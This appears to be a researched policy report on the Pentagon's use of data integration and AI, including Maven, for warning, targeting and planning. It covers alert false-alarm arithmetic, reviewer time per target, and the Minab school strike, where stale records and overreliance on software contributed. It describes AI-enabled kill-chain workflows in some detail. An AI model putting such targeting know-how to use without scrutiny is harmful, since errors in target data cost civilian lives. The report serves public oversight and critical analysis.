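Links go down, especially in the Pacific. Defense One reports that Indo-Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii is 9,000 miles from its second-largest data center, and that data from special operations units may go back to Tampa, Florida, before it returns to the troops. Distance alone can't be most of the trouble for a commander, even though Selvam says the race with China is a matter of milliseconds. A signal in optical fiber covers 9,000 miles in less than a tenth of a second, which a person wouldn't notice. The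 delay matters for software that has to go back and forth hundreds of times to complete one task. For people, the bigger delays come from weak links that can't carry much data, and from the reviews and approvals along the way.

The Edge Data Mesh is meant for places with weak network connections. The "edge" is where the troops are, far from the big data centers. The mesh consists of nodes, pieces of equipment that capture, process and store data near the users or sensors. The Chief Digital and AI Office (2024) tested prototypes with larger and smaller nodes through GIDE over three years before awarding a production agreement in late 2024. The government owns the infrastructure, and other companies can connect their software to it.

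DefenseScoop reports that the office wanted the nodes that stayed in the Pacific after GIDE 13 to carry data both ways between units in the field and strategic decision-makers. In principle, a ship that loses its satellite link can still share its node's data with nearby ships, then exchange updates with headquarters once the link returns. Until then, headquarters sees the last position it received for the ship. A good display would show how old that position is, but there is no public information on whether this one does.

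During Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the CDAO sent nodes linked to Maven to forces under Central Command. Stanley told Congress in May that four more were on their way. He also said that in the first days of the campaign, Iranian drones and missiles had attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the kind of buildings that cloud services depend on.

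Selvam and Joshua Hobgood of Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, plan smaller computer clusters that would each support a battalion instead of a whole division. Hobgood says they first assumed there would be connectivity until a conflict began, with most of the AI running in Amazon's cloud. They came to think that smaller models could run in the field on little power. This is encouraging, but a model cut off from the cloud has only the data its own node has collected, and a small unit's node may have detailed data on the next valley but none on the next country.

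### The War Data Platform and stale records

The Pentagon's other answer is to bring the data together. Its main repository has been Advana, which grew out of a 2017 law on managing the Pentagon's business data and held 65.7 petabytes by May 2025. Early in 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to separate Advana's financial data from a new War Data Platform for warfighting and intelligence, as MeriTalk reported. In May the CDAO said the platform drew on some 4,000 data sources from more than 55 organizations. Stanley says his team added dozens of new feeds during Epic Fury, in formats the applications could use immediately. The data his team opened up included GATES, which tracks air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES, which tracks the movement of patients.

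Stanley calls the platform a "single source of truth". A year earlier, CDAO officials had told GAO that there would be no single data repository or integration layer across the Pentagon. Either the policy changed with the leadership or he is using the phrase loosely, for a catalog that points to data elsewhere. The difference matters to anyone relying on the screen, because a copy starts to go out of date immediately. If the repository copies a depot's records at midnight and the depot ships out its missiles in the morning, a planner that afternoon will count missiles that have gone.

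The best evidence on the quality of such data is the DoW Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). Between July 2024 and November 2025, auditors examined how Advana takes in data from 387 non-financial systems. The CDAO had no general checks that this data was complete and had plausible values, although it ran such checks on financial data. When a transfer failed, the software produced an error message but didn't automatically send it to the source system's owners, who could fix the problem. The CDAO had connected 78 systems without a written agreement on who was responsible for what.

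The auditors examined three systems closely, and users of all three had written their own checks, so the gap is smaller in practice than on paper, at least where users are diligent. The auditors didn't test whether the data was wrong, and staff could name only a few cases in which senior leaders routinely used Advana's non-financial data. The decisions the auditors thought could suffer included those about munitions and the time needed to refill stocks, which any commander planning a long campaign has to get right.

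The Pentagon's reply is more worrying than the findings. Its Deputy Under Secretary for Research and Engineering acknowledged that the source systems contain inaccurate and incomplete data, but argued that the systems' owners and users were responsible for checking it. This is partly reasonable, since a munitions officer knows better than a central office whether 400 is a plausible number of missiles. But the Deputy Under Secretary also rejected the recommendation to add a banner warning users that the data might be inaccurate or incomplete, so officers see wrong numbers displayed the same way as correct ones.

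The audit covered Advana but not the War Data Platform or Maven. The War Data Platform is a conversion of Advana, and outsiders can't yet tell whether it inherited Advana's weaknesses or the CDAO fixed them during the conversion. Stale records matter most when they are used to direct weapons, and they are at issue in the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, during Epic Fury.

### Who may see it

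Classification probably delays more data than any technical fault does. Command and control data usually shows the current location of forces and can reveal how the United States located them, so officials classify it highly. Data at each classification level often has to stay on its own network, and moving it to a network at another level requires a controlled gateway called a "cross-domain solution". Selvam says that working on this problem has consumed his 18 months in the job.

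The rules make it easier to restrict data than to release it. The military departments can classify data, but this doesn't give them the authority to move it between classification levels, and officials at the commands told GAO that this caused some of the longest delays. The NOFORN marking bars all foreigners from access. Officials described a secret database that is critical to cooperation between Australia, Britain and the United States but is marked NOFORN, so the Australians and British can't use it. Staff find such markings hard to change even when everyone agrees that they are too strict. Neither the CDAO nor the cross-functional team behind CJADC2 can change the policy.

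In 2021 VanHerck said that modern software made it possible to decide which allied nations saw what "in a matter of hours and days", instead of the usual months or years. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) found that the Pentagon was still sharing classified information through many separate networks, most of them bilateral.

VanHerck was probably right about the software. The older approach protects the network, so anyone admitted to it can see more or less everything on it. Showing Japan and Australia different things therefore requires two networks. The newer approach, "data-centric security", protects each piece of data. A tag on each item records who may read it, and the system checks the reader's identity at every request. One network could then serve every ally, with each seeing only the data it is allowed to read.

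This works only if everyone tags data the same way, but the Inspector General found that the Pentagon had no standard for tagging data on the networks it shares with partners. An officer who writes a report for only some allies has to trust that the system will interpret the tags as intended. The evaluators concluded that the technology was advancing faster than the policy.

The Air Force is building the intended solution, the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE), which would offer chat, email, files, voice and video to the commands and their partners. The evaluators found no clear criteria for what SABRE had to do before release. The program's staff said such software is unlikely ever to have a defined finished state, which is reasonable but doesn't explain the lack of criteria for a first version. Meanwhile, Central Command and Indo-Pacific Command were each developing their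 own network to connect their partners, which looks a lot like the problem SABRE was supposed to solve.

There has been some progress on this. In March 2025 the Pentagon approved a standard method for judging the risk of data-centric networks, and officials agreed to set the tagging standard and the release criteria. How well sharing works in the Pacific today is secret. The DoW Inspector General issued its *Evaluation of the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command’s Intelligence Sharing with Coalition Partners* (2026) in February without a public version.

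As a result, what the map shows about the bomber depends on the headquarters. An ally whose fighters are closest to it may see an unidentified dot, or nothing, because the identification came from a satellite that the United States doesn't discuss.

### How software raises an alert

Once data is coming in, software can monitor it for signs of trouble. VanHerck explained the method in 2021 using the example of a car park near a competitor's forces. The software records how many cars are usually parked there. Staff set a limit, and the software raises an alert when the count exceeds it. Someone then points another sensor, such as an imaging satellite, at the site for a closer look.

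Suppose the car park holds 200 cars on a normal day and the count typically varies by about 15 (its standard deviation). If the variation follows a bell curve, a limit of 245 cars will produce an alert by chance on about one day in 740. A limit of 230 will catch smaller changes but also produce a chance alert on about one day in 44. Real counts are less regular because car parks also fill up for inspections, training courses and family days, and the software cannot account for these events unless someone enters them.

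VanHerck said machines could also tell how many aircraft were parked on a ramp, whether a submarine was getting ready to leave or whether a missile was about to launch. These tasks get harder in that order. Counting aircraft depends mainly on good images. But a submarine preparing for a routine patrol looks much like one preparing for war, and even a perfect count of the boxes on the pier won't show which is which.

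Northern Command had practiced a related but easier kind of prediction. In 2020, according to Defense One, it combined reports from troops carrying tablets with data from retailers to predict supply shortages and Covid outbreaks. Shortages were common that year, so the staff could soon check its predictions. Attacks by a major power are so rare that there is almost no chance to check software that warns of them.

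### Days of warning

GIDE 1 was the first try at AI alerts about a major power's movements, and GIDE 2 combined data from sensors in every domain with the tools for planning a response. VanHerck made the strongest claims after GIDE 3. He said that the command could now act ahead of events instead of reacting, that he was "talking not minutes and hours, I'm talking days", and that the command had been doing this for more than a year. At that point he hadn't scheduled GIDE 4, and Northern Command has published nothing about any warnings from it.

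He said that analysts might previously not have looked at a satellite image for days, and that software now examined it within minutes. He stressed that the information wasn't new, only unprocessed until later. This makes the claim of "days of advanced warning" quite believable, because if pictures used to wait three days for an analyst, software that examines them on arrival does save three days. But the time saved is between taking a picture and looking at it. It doesn't mean that the software could predict an attack three days ahead, although the phrase sounds that way.

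VanHerck's best-known example was explicitly hypothetical. In an interview with Breaking Defense during GIDE 3, he asked the reporter to imagine that satellites, intercepted signals and social media had given three more days' notice of Russia's build-up near Ukraine in March 2021. Diplomats and allies could have used the time to negotiate or take up positions. He didn't say that the tools had detected the build-up early, or that anyone had tested them on data from that period.

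The example is also awkward in another way. An alert that Russian troops were moving would have been correct, but many of them pulled back that spring, so a warning that Russia was about to attack would have been wrong. Russia invaded in February 2022 after another build-up. American officials had months of warning and announced the build-up to the world, but that didn't deter the attack.

Northern Command never published the information an outsider would need to check the claims. It didn't say how many alerts the software raised, how many were false, what the software missed, or which past events it was tested on, if any. It also didn't compare the software with a team of analysts. It had good reason not to publish the list of watched car parks, but an overall false-alarm rate would have revealed much less.

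GAO's list of projects includes an AI system at Northern Command that is meant to help users "anticipate, monitor, and respond to destabilizing activities" in its region, so the work continued in some form. The list gives no error rates for this system either.

### What one alert is worth

The real figures are missing, so this example uses invented ones. Software watches 1,000 sites, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance on any given day that a real preparation for attack is under way. The software flags a site 95 percent of the time when a preparation is under way and 1 percent of the time when none is.

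Over 1,000 days, the software makes a million checks. In 100 of them a real preparation is under way, and it flags 95. In the other 999,900 it raises 9,999 false alarms. About 0.9 percent of its 10,094 flags are therefore correct, and the staff would get about ten false alarms a day.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the chance of a real preparation before the flag, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flag is right is

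*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber true ones. Raising detection from 95 to 100 percent hardly changes the probability that an alarm is true, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises that probability to nearly 9 percent.

The detector is still useful because it lets analysts find 95 percent of the real cases by examining about 1 percent of all cases. A flagged site is about 90 times more likely than an average one to be a real case. That is enough to justify pointing a satellite at the site, which is the use VanHerck described, but nowhere near enough to justify moving a bomber squadron.

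If an independent radio detector with the same error rates as the car counter also picks up more radio traffic near the site, the chance that an attack is really in preparation rises to 47 percent. When nothing is going on, the two detectors will both raise a false alarm only once in 10,000 checks, about as often as a real preparation occurs. A third independent source that agrees raises the chance to 99 percent.

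Sources are rarely that independent. A routine exercise fills the car park and increases radio traffic. If half of the car counter's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the radio detector, the chance that a warning is real when both detectors flag is less than 2 percent.

| Evidence | Chance that a real preparation is under way |
|---|---|
| Car count alone | 0.9% |
| Car count and radio traffic, independent | 47% |
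| Three independent sources | 99% |
| Car count and radio traffic, 1 in 10 false alarms with a shared cause | 8% |
| Car count and radio traffic, half of false alarms with a shared cause | 1.8% |

So a headquarters needs to know why two sources agree, and a shared picture can make this harder to see. Eleven commands looking at the same flag have only one piece of evidence, but if each hears that the other ten are concerned, they may feel they have eleven. The old phone chain was slow, but each person in it could ask the caller what the radar had detected.

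An opponent can also shift the baseline that warning software uses to detect unusual activity. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal in 1973, and Israel mobilized in May for an attack that didn't come. When Egypt attacked in October, it used another exercise as cover. Software that had recorded that year's movements would have learned to treat them as ordinary.

The starting chance goes up in a crisis. If officials think the chance of a real preparation at a site is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the same flag from the same detector is right 49 percent of the time. It is reasonable for them to take the crisis into account. But the 1 in 100 is an estimate made by frightened people, and most of the new alarm comes from that estimate, with very little from the activity in the car park.

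In 2021 a reporter asked VanHerck whether assumptions about an adversary's intentions could create a self-fulfilling loop. He answered that humans still made all the decisions, and that the tools would reduce the risk of escalation because early information lets leaders pick up the phone or position forces, while late information leaves them reacting. He's right about the phone call, which does little harm if the alarm is false, but positioning forces could start the loop the reporter described. The other side also has satellites, and presumably software that counts cars, and when it sees American forces move it may move its own. Those movements would set off more American alerts, which would seem to confirm the first one.

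## From target to strike

Because a missile strike on the wrong building cannot be undone, the US military puts a series of checks between finding a possible target and striking it. The Maven Smart System now supports most of these checks.

How much the software helps depends on whether a target is deliberate or dynamic. Planners choose deliberate targets in advance, and these are usually fixed sites such as a headquarters. Dynamic targets turn up during the fighting, like a missile launcher driving out of its shelter. Software that spots objects in images is a great help in finding the launcher. The headquarters was found years ago, so planners mainly need to know whether the file on it is still right. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, described the military's AI as designed mostly for unknown or moving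 targets.

### The workflow

The table divides the work into eight steps, though headquarters name and group them differently and often run several at once. It combines general US targeting practice with accounts of Maven from CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Albergotti's report and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

| Step | What software does | What people do | Who holds authority |
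|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | Scans images and signals and flags possible objects | Analysts decide which flags deserve a closer look | Intelligence staff |
| 2. Identification | Proposes a label and shows other data on the same place | Analysts confirm or reject the label | Intelligence staff, to the standard of certainty in the rules of engagement |
| 3. Nomination | Puts the target in a shared queue; can sort and rank lists | Planners explain what a strike would achieve | Targeting staff propose; the commander sets priorities |
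| 4. Legal and collateral-damage review | Models the blast and the likely harm nearby | Specialists check the estimate; lawyers apply the law of war | Lawyers advise; the commander decides |
| 5. Matching to a weapon | Suggests units, munitions, routes and fuel | Planners choose a pairing | The commander who controls the unit |
| 6. Approval | Carries the file to the approving officer | An officer approves, refuses or asks for more | The combatant commander or a delegate; some strikes go higher |
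| 7. Strike | Sends target data to the unit | A crew fires or holds back | Unit commander and crew, within their orders |
| 8. Assessment | Compiles damage reports and proposes new target lists | Analysts judge the damage | Intelligence staff assess; a commander orders any second strike |

Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to spare analysts sixteen-hour days of watching drone video by having software detect objects in it. In the Pentagon's most recent public data, published in a 2024 Bloomberg report and cited by Air Force Times in March 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but at 60 percent, an analyst who accepted every label would do worse than one working without it. Maven helps when it shows analysts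 where to look and they check each label themselves, which is the arrangement CSIS describes.

Nomination used to mean moving a target by hand from one system to the next. In a March Palantir video described by ABC 17 News, CDAO head Cameron Stanley showed how a detected object now moves into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. A language model, at that time Anthropic's Claude, could also list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to Klare. A ranking has some influence even if nobody follows it blindly, because an officer with 300 files and time to read 50 properly will probably read the top 50.

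Public accounts of Maven give the least detail on the legal and collateral-damage review. The military has long used modeling software to estimate how far a blast will reach and how many civilians are likely to be inside it, and it is unclear how much of that work has moved into Maven. Even when a model predicts the missile's effects accurately, its estimate of civilians can be badly wrong if the map shows a school as a barracks.

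Stanley told a Palantir conference that Maven matches weapons to targets by identifying the friendly unit best placed to strike and generating a plan with routes and munitions. A commander can go from finding a target to "actioning" it in one system by clicking on a screen.

None of this changes who may approve a strike, and the rules of engagement still determine which strikes need higher approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for instance, a strike that planners expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from Washington. The rules for Iran in 2026 are classified.

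According to Klare, the system can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. This is useful if a launcher survived. But if two missiles destroy the intended building, the damage report will record a success even if that building was the wrong target.

### The Joint Fires Network

Indo-Pacific Command is developing its own software for the middle of this workflow. In a war in the western Pacific, a Navy destroyer, an Air Force bomber and an Army missile battery might all have the same enemy ship in range. If each service works from its own picture of the battle, all three may fire at that ship and none at the one behind it, wasting scarce long-range missiles.

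The Joint Fires Network is meant to prevent it. "Fires" is the military term for using weapons against a target. GAO describes the network as giving the theater's decision-makers a lasting common picture of targets and applications for planning and carrying out strikes across services and partners. The network therefore covers matching weapons to targets across the whole theater, well above the level of the officer who approves one launcher.

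HigherGov's *Joint Fires Network (JFN)*, a summary of the 2026 budget request, lists $24 million for the year to help turn a prototype into a program of record, which has its own lasting budget line and formal management. As of June 2025, an Air Force office was planned to lead the effort, and the CDAO would oversee the budget. The plans also included a first operations center at Indo-Pacific Command and later links to the Cyber, Space, Strategic and European Commands.

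The network runs inside the "special access" domain, which restricts information to people cleared for that program. This is sensible for a display of what the United States can see and hit in the Pacific, but it is an odd starting point for a network the Pentagon wants to extend to allies, because officials struggle to share even far less sensitive data.

The overlap with Maven is considerable, because both offer a shared picture of targets and help match weapons to them. Indo-Pacific Command officials told GAO they needed guidance on which efforts to prioritize among so many approaches to the same problems.

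### What the productivity figures count

GAO's 2025 audit contains the two best-known measurements of faster targeting. One is a tenfold rise in the number of targets that Central Command can "identify and act on" within 24 hours. The command attributes the rise to data-sharing and processing tools demonstrated at a GIDE event. The figure measures capacity, not how many targets the command struck. GAO doesn't give the starting number or say which event it was.

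Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, ten times what they could process before Maven. That implies an earlier baseline of about 100 a day. This could be independent support for Central Command's figure, but more likely one account is repeating the other.

The other measurement comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose targeting team processed 55 targets a day in support of a "contingency operation". Its officials believe that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 a day in the future, about 90 times as many. GAO doesn't name the operation, but it mentions the corps's nine-month deployment to Germany in 2022, when war in Ukraine had heightened tension in Eastern Europe. If that was the operation, nobody in the corps was firing at these targets, and "processed" means that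 the team had prepared them for somebody else to use.

According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. That is a 99 percent reduction in staff if the two teams did comparable work.

The Pentagon argues that the tools improve both speed and accuracy, but these figures measure only speed. A headquarters that handles ten times as many targets with the same error rate makes ten times as many errors. Even if the software halves the error rate, the headquarters still makes five times as many.

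### Thirteen thousand targets

Operation Epic Fury, which President Trump ordered, is by far the largest test of this way of working. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House accounting of 8 April that Klare cites. These included over 2,000 command and control targets, 1,500 air defense targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. The number of strikes can differ from the number of targets, since a single base can need many missiles and one aircraft can hit several vehicles.

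The pace slowed over time. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. That is roughly 460 a day over the first 12 days, compared with fewer than 300 a day for the remaining 7,500 or so. The slowdown is consistent with planners spending years preparing a long list and working through it from the top, although Iran's dwindling forces would produce the same pattern.

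On the day of Cooper's announcement, Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". The military then struck thousands more targets. Trump may have been exaggerating, but if he was partly right, staff found or promoted many of the later targets during the war, and Maven would matter most in that work. The Pentagon hasn't said how many of the 13,000 targets the software detected or nominated. Stanley testified that Maven and the War Data Platform had "enabled" the strikes, which could mean that the software found the targets or only that staff had its map open.

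The usage figures don't settle this either. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, use of Maven rose 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones from one month to the next. The peak daily number of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, rose about 45-fold to about 20 billion, or perhaps 30 million pages of text. Stanley told Congress that the number of users had increased fourfold and daily "AI data consumption" eightfold, but did not say since when.

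These numbers show that staffs used language models heavily during the war, but not that the models picked targets. Maven's users can have it summarize intelligence reports, draft possible plans and build small applications, and an AI agent that rereads a long document fifty times uses fifty times as many tokens as one that reads it once. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from Iran.

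### Days into seconds, weeks to hours

Stanley also made two separate claims about speed in his testimony. He said that the tools had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds" and that they had cut the time it takes "to synchronize targeting" in Central Command's region from weeks to hours.

Synchronizing means getting many headquarters and units to agree on who strikes what, when and with which support, so that a bomber doesn't arrive before anyone has dealt with the air defenses. Replacing slides and phone calls with one shared queue could plausibly cut the time this takes from weeks to hours, because people would still talk but wouldn't have to wait for the next meeting.

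"Days into seconds" can't describe the same thing. Cooper used almost the same words on 11 March, but he was talking about "processes" and had just described sifting through vast amounts of data. His narrower claim is much more believable, since an analyst might take days to search a year of satellite pictures for one type of vehicle and software might take seconds. Stanley's version covers targeting as a whole, and taken literally it leaves no time for a lawyer to read the file. Neither man published a method, so it is unclear which tasks anyone timed.

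### How many minutes for each target

Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day. How long that leaves for review depends on the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon hasn't published, so the staffing here is assumed. If *n* people each work a 12-hour shift every day and do nothing but review, and *t* targets come through each day, the average time per target in minutes is

720 × *n* / *t*.

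Keeping a single approving desk open around the clock takes two people. The table also shows six reviewers, which might be a small legal team, and groups of 20 and 100.

| Reviewers | 55 a day (XVIII Airborne Corps) | 342 a day (Epic Fury average) | 1,000 a day (its first day) | 5,000 a day (the corps's hope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 6 | 79 minutes | 13 minutes | 4 minutes | 52 seconds |
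| 20 | 4.4 hours | 42 minutes | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 22 hours | 3.5 hours | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |

The 42 minutes are person-minutes, so if an intelligence analyst, a collateral-damage specialist and a lawyer must all review each target, they have 14 minutes each. Breaks during the twelve hours would reduce that further.

The average understates the scrutiny some targets received, because staff had prepared many of them long before the war. Albergotti reports that Central Command keeps a target list compiled over decades and scrutinized by military lawyers, and that reviewers normally look at a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If four in five targets came from that list and needed only a five-minute recheck, twenty reviewers would have more than three hours for each of the roughly 68 new targets a day, which is a reasonable amount of time.

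The weak point in this arrangement is the five-minute recheck, which has to catch any file that has become wrong since it was written.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organization that tracks civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The school had begun sending pupils home because the war had started. Many parents said the warning came half an hour or less before the missiles.

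The school stood on land that had once belonged to the neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and they had separate entrances by early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still showed a military site there. Officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike, people briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026).

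The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a long summary of a Bloomberg investigation in a partisan newsletter, reports that an analyst spotted the changes to the site in 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database. The correct information existed inside the US government for seven years, but the people choosing the target couldn't see it, which is almost exactly the failure that CJADC2 is supposed to prevent.

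Explanations of why nobody caught the error have shifted over the year, and nearly all come from unnamed officials. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the compound was a deliberate target from the old list. They said AI might well have prevented the disaster, since comparing old and new satellite images would have shown the wall. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

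In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which recounted the CNN report. The sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike.

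The latest findings came out in September. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had told Bloomberg about a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. According to Erfan's summary, the order for a large assault came only days before the war, and Maven cut the staff work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. The command's civilian-harm team had also shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

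The July and September accounts seem to conflict. In one, people ignored the software's warnings, and in the other, they trusted software that gave no warning. The accounts could both be true if they describe different people, or if the target-development platform and Maven are different systems and the alerts in one never reached the officer using the other. Only the full report would show which explanation is right, and lawmakers were already demanding its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

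The evidence suggests that software played an indirect part. The false record came from people and an outdated database, and no published account suggests that AI invented the target or misread an image of it. Software probably contributed by letting a headquarters prepare targets faster than it rechecked them, and by giving staff reason to believe that something else was rechecking them. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers missed. By November, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), civilian protection had become a focus of the company's message.

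The new function is worth having, but the simplest safeguard needs no AI. It is a rule that blocks any target whose latest confirmed image is older than a set limit until a named officer signs for it. If the July account is right, people clicked past the alerts, which is a reason to insist on both the block and the signature.

The military was also slow to examine its own mistake. Analysts had completed the first stages of the usual assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. But by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, a broader review of all the imagery and intelligence, according to sources cited by Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had announced a separate investigation in March.

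### Who makes the final decision

In his March video, Cooper said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Defense One (2026) noted that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, and nothing published about Minab suggests that the software approved the strike. Cooper's claim is very likely true as a statement about authority.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses argued that human approval may not amount to human control when AI takes a larger part in identifying targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a machine tells them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's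 founding director, also sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

Defenders of the tools reply that people working alone also make terrible mistakes. Stanley wants humans and machines to work in teams and catch each other's errors. He said the human would supply context and legal judgment, which would "drastically reduce the errors". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

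Deptula's distinction is clear, but it leaves out the case that most worries critics, in which the software only supports the decision and the officer still has no real chance to refuse. To refuse, an officer needs enough time to read the file and some information from another source. The reviewers at Minab may have had a few minutes, but without a newer image to compare with the old one, they would have had little reason to doubt the target even with a whole afternoon. The critics' emphasis on speed is a little too narrow, because more time helps only if officers can use it to check the target against independent information.

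The Pentagon could measure whether review has become a formality. It could publish the share of nominated targets that reviewers reject, and whether that share falls on busy days. It could also test reviewers with planted errors, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray displays and count how many the screeners catch. An exercise could test a targeting staff the same way, by including a few clinics and schools among the barracks nominated as targets.

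This would require better records than the Pentagon has kept so far. After 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it couldn't determine whether AI had been involved, according to Tech Policy Press.

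## How the tools generate and compare plans

A commander has usually chosen a plan before anyone approves a target, and the plan is what makes the target worth hitting. For example, the Secretary of Defense might order a combatant commander to keep a strait open to shipping when a hostile state has hidden mobile anti-ship missiles along the coast. The commander could strike the launchers, strike the launchers and the air defenses around them, or reroute the ships and wait.

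### How a staff does it by hand

Under US joint doctrine, the staff first works out what the order requires and what limits apply, and the commander gives guidance. Planners then draft several courses of action. Each must be adequate for the mission, feasible with the forces and supplies available, acceptable in cost and risk, and complete. The options must also differ from one another, because busy staffs tend to produce one plan they like and two variations on it.

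The staff next war-games the options, with some officers playing the enemy. The group works through each move, the likely response and the answer to that response. The staff then compares the options on criteria such as speed, losses and risk, often in a table of weighted scores, and recommends one. The commander accepts it, changes it, combines it with another or asks the staff for more work. Once the commander has chosen a plan, planners write the order.

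Planning takes days in a crisis and many months for a major war plan. When time is short, staffs draft fewer options and rush the war game, even though the war game is where they would discover that a plan doesn't work. The argument for software is that it could give them more time for both.

### Drafting the papers and checking the supplies

Software is already good at writing up plans that officers have devised. The Modern War Institute at West Point published one brigade staff's account of using an AI tool this way. In the twelfth hour of planning, the lead planner put on a headset and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, the tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format.

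Breaking Defense (2026) reported a similar division of labor in an Army brigade that could send its battalions a warning order in under half an hour with AI's help. The brigade's representative, Bell, didn't find AI helpful for creating courses of action, though he thought it could test them before a battle. He said the time saved on analysis and orders went into war-gaming. War-gaming is probably the best use of that time both for a brigade, which has a few thousand soldiers, and for a combatant command, which may direct a hundred thousand or more.

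The best-documented gain in theater planning came from checking plans against supplies. According to GAO, Central Command planners used to gather information separately from the operations and logistics staffs, then combine it in documents and slides to judge whether a course of action was feasible. In a GIDE event, the CDAO connected two large data systems, so a planner can now change a plan and immediately see the supply problems the change would cause. Some other commands have also adopted the capability.

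Suppose the plan for the strait has 60 flights a day from an island base, each using 30 tons of fuel. The flights use 1,800 tons a day but ships deliver only 1,500, so the base's 3,000 tons of stored fuel run out after ten days. Under the old method, planners might have learned this from the logistics staff a day or two later, when someone already favored the plan. With the data joined, the shortage appears as soon as the planner enters the fifty-first flight, and moving ten flights to another base removes it.

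GAO credits the connection between the two systems, without mentioning AI or saying how much time was saved. Any errors in the records also carry over into the check. If the base actually has 1,500 tons in storage, the screen will still show ten days of fuel, though the fuel will last only five.

Around the 1991 Gulf War, Transportation Command began using software called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which cut the time to plan deployments within a theater from four days to hours, according to Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning*. The newer tools mainly add more data and the ability to read ordinary text.

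CSET's *Beyond Targeting* examines the resupply of ammunition to Army artillery and the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. It concludes that the main obstacle was access to the data, and that writing the software was easier. Much of the data exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Theater planners face the same problem. The Marines have a record of every repair to their ground vehicles, but staffs seldom use such records to build theater-level options, according to a Defense One (2026) report on a logistics tool that Marines in the Pacific are testing.

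### Fielded, piloted and announced

Officials tend to describe all the planning tools in the present tense, though some are used daily and others barely exist.

| Tool | Command | Role in planning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined operational and logistics data | Central Command and some others | Shows supply problems as planners change a plan | Fielded |
| AI for routes and weather | Transportation Command | Generates transport options | In use, by its commander's account |
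| Decision Advantage Environment | European Command | Gives the staff a shared picture and workspace | Fielded |
| Joint Sustainment Decision Tool | Indo-Pacific Command, Northern Command and others | Finds supply risks and recommends alternatives | Pilot until at least March 2027 |
| Thunderforge | Indo-Pacific and European Commands | Drafts, war-games and compares plans | Prototype contract in 2025; no published results |
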